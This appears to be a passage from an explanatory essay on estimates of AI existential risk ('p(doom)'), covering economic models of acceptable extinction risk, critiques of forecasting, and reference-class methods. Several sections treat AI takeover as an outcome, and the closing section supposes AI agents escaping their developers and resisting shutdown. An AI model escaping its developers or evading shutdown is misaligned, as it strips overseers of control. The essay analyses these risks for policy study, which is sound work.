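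Growiec and Prettner made up several sets of values to match well-known people's p(doom) figures. They caution that the values are illustrative and don't represent those people's views. Three of the sets give similar p(doom) totals but imply very different futures.

| Values of p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | Transformative AI, no takeover | Takeover that goes well | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
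| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

Someone who believed the second row would expect people to stay in charge and would want to keep it that way. Someone who believed the third would expect AI to take over and probably govern well, and might even look forward to it. The total is a reasonable measure of how worried each person should be, but they can't decide what to do from it alone.

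*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against combining different mechanisms in one universal risk equation. Misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, so better alignment would not prevent such misuse. Adding the probabilities of the paths gives the right total only if no future includes more than one of them. The two paths in Growiec and Prettner's formula cannot overlap, because the second requires a system that was aligned at first. But the formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they acknowledge that the total risk is higher.

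### Comparing AI with other threats

Researchers were already estimating the existential risk from asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics, so estimating it for AI too can help governments decide where to spend money. The estimates are comparable only if they all concern the same event. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for example, thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity but much less likely than AI to cause extinction.

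Growiec and Prettner compare two such sets of estimates. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner describe Ord's total of 1 in 6, including about 10 points from AI, as also being a probability of extinction by 2100. But Ord's figure includes permanent collapse and dystopia, and it covers the hundred years to about 2120, so his estimates should be higher even if he agreed with Metaculus users about everything.

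AI nevertheless makes up about 60% of the total in both cases (3 ÷ 5 and 10 ÷ 16.7). With only two sets of estimates, this could be a coincidence, or it may mean that people agree more about which danger is greatest than about how great it is. If so, one forecaster's ranking of risks, based on a consistent definition, could be more useful than any single estimate behind it.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

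The decision to build AGI seems to require a probability of catastrophe, since people have to weigh the danger against the benefits. The economist Charles Jones modelled this choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes before switching it off. His simplest example uses these assumptions:

- Each year of running the AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10%, compared with normal US growth of about 2%.
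- Each year also carries a 1% chance that everyone dies.
- A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Jones bases this on American figures of roughly $250,000 and $40,000.
- Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they already are. Economists call this logarithmic utility.

At the start, another year with the AI costs a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, or 0.01 × 6 = 0.06. The gain is 0.10, so society should continue. As people get richer, however, they have more to lose. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when a year of life is worth

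0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10 years' consumption

With logarithmic utility, that value goes up by one each time consumption grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. It has to rise from 6 to 10, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% a year, this takes 40 years. The chance that everyone dies along the way is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

Under these assumptions, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a two-in-three chance of living standards 55 times higher. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the expected loss from even the first year is 0.12. This exceeds the gain of 0.10, so society should never start. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up". He chose them to show how much the answer can depend on a small difference in risk.

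The answer depends just as heavily on how much people value extra wealth. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When the coefficient is 2, the value of extra consumption falls much faster as people get richer. With a 1% annual risk, society should then run the AI for only 4.5 years and accept about a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at the moment it adopts the AI. Jones calculated the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

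| Coefficient of risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is not worth much extra risk, because consumption can only make people so much better off. Longer lives are worth far more. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones points out that this benefit is measured in the same units as the danger.

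A more precise p(doom) would change the decision only if it moved the estimate across the limit on acceptable risk. If the limit is 4.9%, people who put the risk at 10% and 50% should both refuse to adopt the AI. If it is 29%, only the first should adopt it. The limit ranges from about 2% to over 90% depending on what people value and the benefits they expect from AI, so two people with the same p(doom) could reasonably make opposite choices.

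They would also need the probability that everyone dies *if* society adopts the AI, because the limits in Jones's second model apply to that probability. A p(doom) that included comfortable disempowerment would be too high to compare with those limits, since survivors would still enjoy their lives. One that already allowed for the chance that nobody builds AGI would be too low.

Growiec and Prettner found that much less risk is acceptable. With 30% growth, a risk aversion of 1.5 and future welfare discounted by 3% a year, they calculate that a planner acting for humanity should tolerate at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. (Their text says 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.) The same planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. These results are consistent because, at a 3% discount rate, welfare after 196 years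 gets only about 0.28% of the total weight.

Growiec and Prettner's limit is so low mainly because of how they value life. Their results imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's figure and their other assumptions, the limit would be about 16%. Their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety would still be plausible at that level, but the case for rejecting transformative AI altogether would be much weaker.

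### Whether such a probability can have a basis

None of these arguments shows that anyone can estimate the probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate it well enough to guide governments. They write that p(doom) serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They think people should ask for the evidence behind forecasts of AI doom, just as they would if someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

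A forecaster could support a probability with past cases. Car insurers do this when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a "reference class" of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20%. Political events are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is harder still, because no past event resembles the creation of a superintelligence. They do not think anyone can use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to predict whether people will build one or lose control of it.

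Without past cases, a forecaster could use a reliable theory to estimate a probability. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts, which follow physical laws. No comparable theory exists for how societies will build and control AI.

The remaining option is to trust forecasters' personal judgement, but nobody has a track record of predicting events like this one. Success on ordinary questions is a poor substitute, because errors in small probabilities are hard to detect. A forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters when the true chance is 0.01%. Probably none of them would happen, but there would be a 37% chance of that (0.99¹⁰⁰) even if the 1% estimates were correct. The outcome would therefore be only weak evidence that the estimates were a hundred times too high.

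Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of AI risk only as a basis for public policy. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and think it may help companies. But a government has to justify its actions to the people they burden. If it banned developers from releasing their models openly, those developers could fairly ask how it arrived at its probability.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

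In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AGI has no precedent, but uses as reference classes several kinds of past event that its arrival might resemble. For each, he estimates how often something like extinction followed, or what share of resources the newcomer came to control. The table gives his weighted averages for a fifty-year period.

| Reference class | Extinction or similar failure | Control of resources or similar change |
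|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | 6.7% of other species die out | 6.0% of resources |
| Known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions that seemed dangerous or important | 3.9% | 13.7% chance of transforming society |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% of the economy |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% of resources |
| Consumer products | 2.3% have a serious defect | – |

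Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average was between 0.03% and 4%. AGI's expected share of the resources that humans now control was much higher, at 5% to 60%. He suggests that total existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, lies between the two ranges. If he is right, a forecaster who switches from extinction to the broader event should expect a much higher probability.

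The method involves a lot of judgement. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule that gives a probability of 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) after n inventions without a disaster. Counting seven broad kinds of dangerous invention gives about 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions from the same history gives about 0.6%. Consumer products are also a doubtful comparison, because a company can recall a faulty product but nobody could recall an AI system that had taken over.

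Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps picking the examples that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that some examples are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low probability. People who compare AGI's effect on humans to humans' effect on other animals have more reason to worry than those who compare AGI to asteroids.

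His results partly support both sides. The highest estimate for extinction is more than 1,600 times the lowest, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if the choice of class were mostly intuition. A government could not base a precise budget on such a range. But the range gives some reason to doubt both an estimate of one in a billion and one of 99%, so the past may be slightly more informative than they claim. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and presents the figures as starting points for people to adjust.

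### Whether a decision implies a probability anyway

Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to name a number. A government that accepts the assumptions behind Jones's 4.9% limit acts as though the risk is below 4.9% if it allows companies to build the AI, and above 4.9% if it bans the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Presumably officials think an invasion very unlikely, and they reached that view without a reference class.

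A decision reveals less than a forecast would, because it shows only whether someone's estimate is above or below the highest risk they would accept, and only if that limit is known. A government that banned the AI might have estimated the risk at 3% with a limit of 1.9%, or at 50% with a limit of 29%. An implied probability can also be as baseless as a stated one, so the reply does not meet the demand for a public justification.

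However, that demand applies to permission as well as bans. A government that lets companies build AGI exposes people to a risk many of them consider serious, and it can't prove to them that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late. Their objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that doing nothing is neutral.

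### King's case against the term

Isaac King objects to the term p(doom) rather than to forecasting. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), he lists some of the term's meanings, including the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that people die soon after AGI or superintelligence arrives. People who don't say which meaning they intend can end up arguing about different questions, such as whether language models can become AGI and whether superintelligence would be hard to align.

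One reader replied that the differences used to matter less, because if superintelligence seized power within a few years of the first AGI, the chance of doom soon after AGI would be almost the same as the chance of doom ever. The reader added that people now worry about a much wider range of dangers, many of which would unfold more slowly.

King also thinks the term puts people off. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, so attaching one to a strange claim makes it easy to reject both. He notes that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change without asking everyone for a percentage. Some people now use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to a group, which makes the number a less honest report of what they believe. He suggests naming the exact event to people who understand probability, and otherwise using ordinary language such as "We're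 gambling with our lives".

King describes his argument as speculation, but the warnings of September 2026 roughly test it. Coxon gave no percentage and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", almost exactly the wording King had recommended. His post had far more views than Hubinger's ">10%". This fits King's advice, although Coxon's resignation was news in itself and views do not show that anyone was persuaded. Hubinger's number also received heavy press coverage, so an explicit probability can reach the public too.

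A commenter on King's post objected that people tend to hear p(doom) as a fixed fact about nature, although it depends on what they do, and thought this encouraged fatalism. Giving two figures, such as 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they regulate AI effectively, would avoid this problem and show how much regulation might achieve.

King's objections are mostly reasons to replace the term with a fuller description. They do not count against choosing extinction or permanent disempowerment as the event, if speakers say which they mean, by when, and under what conditions.

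### Attention to other harms

Some critics accept that the event would be terrible but think talk of it draws attention away from other problems. Harford complains that AI companies have distracted people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and argues that the most dangerous risks are the ones people stop watching. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that a focus on superintelligence and extinction works against a broader idea of AI safety.

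This objection holds only if concern about extinction draws attention or money away from nearer problems, and it is not clear that it does. Growiec and Prettner observe that AI regulation still deals mainly with privacy and intellectual property, which suggests that talk of extinction has not crowded out lawmakers' nearer concerns. Some measures also help with both kinds of problem. California's rules for advanced AI apply to incidents with just over 50 casualties, and the same reporting duties could give early warning of something worse. But those rules don't address discrimination or lost jobs, so people who care most about these harms have some reason to complain if catastrophes dominate the debate.

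### The value of future people

Parfit and Bostrom give great weight to people who do not exist yet. Many philosophers reject this. They think it is good to make people happy but see no loss in failing to create happy people. A commenter on King's post recalls that critics called the emphasis on future people "mathematical blackmail", because a large enough future can justify any expense, however unlikely the danger. The commenter thinks more people became concerned about AI when advocates began to argue that the danger was not unlikely. Another commenter suspected that estimates of the probability of doom had risen partly because the older argument had failed, though progress in AI could also explain the rise.

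Concern about extinction does not depend on valuing future people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP annually if the money reduced the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations counted for nothing. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

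These calculations justify spending money on AI risk, but extinction has no special importance in them. Someone who cares only about people alive today should consider a 10% chance that half of them die as bad as a 5% chance that all of them do, since the expected number of deaths is the same. In his 2023 model, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that allowing for this could lower the acceptable risk. If the two are equally bad and future generations are given no value, a forecast of expected deaths would be a better guide than p(doom).

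Giving more weight to future people can raise the extinction risk someone would accept as well as lower it. Jones gave future generations more weight in a version of his model where AI brings infinite consumption. With a risk aversion of 2 and no change in the death rate, the acceptable chance of extinction fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable chance rose from 30% to 91%. In his model, the benefit of longer lives for countless future people outweighed a very large risk that they would never exist. Readers who find this absurd can reject the model's assumptions.

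### Smaller losses and intermediate steps

A forecaster can be proved wrong only if people agree on what would count as the event and then wait for the deadline. Harford notes that this test is unsatisfactory when the event is everyone's death, so he sees an advantage in the Automated AI Risk Outlook's forecasts of smaller losses that people can check.

Harford also questions whether even an accurate number would help much. He tells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether customers would buy that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. The forecast could have been exactly right and still left the company unprepared. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the true p(doom) was 10% would not know whether to prepare for an engineered plague or a takeover by AI.

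One solution is to forecast the steps that lead to a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides these into an initial failure, its spread, people's failure to intervene, and their failure to recover, and argues that each step needs its own evidence. A successful cyberattack by an AI system, for example, is evidence about the first step but provides little evidence about whether survivors could rebuild civilization. Two people whose p(doom) figures are 2% and 40% might agree that AI agents will escape from their developers within five years and disagree only about whether anyone could then shut the agents down. They could settle part of that disagreement by testing how quickly companies can shut down agents that have spread across many computers.
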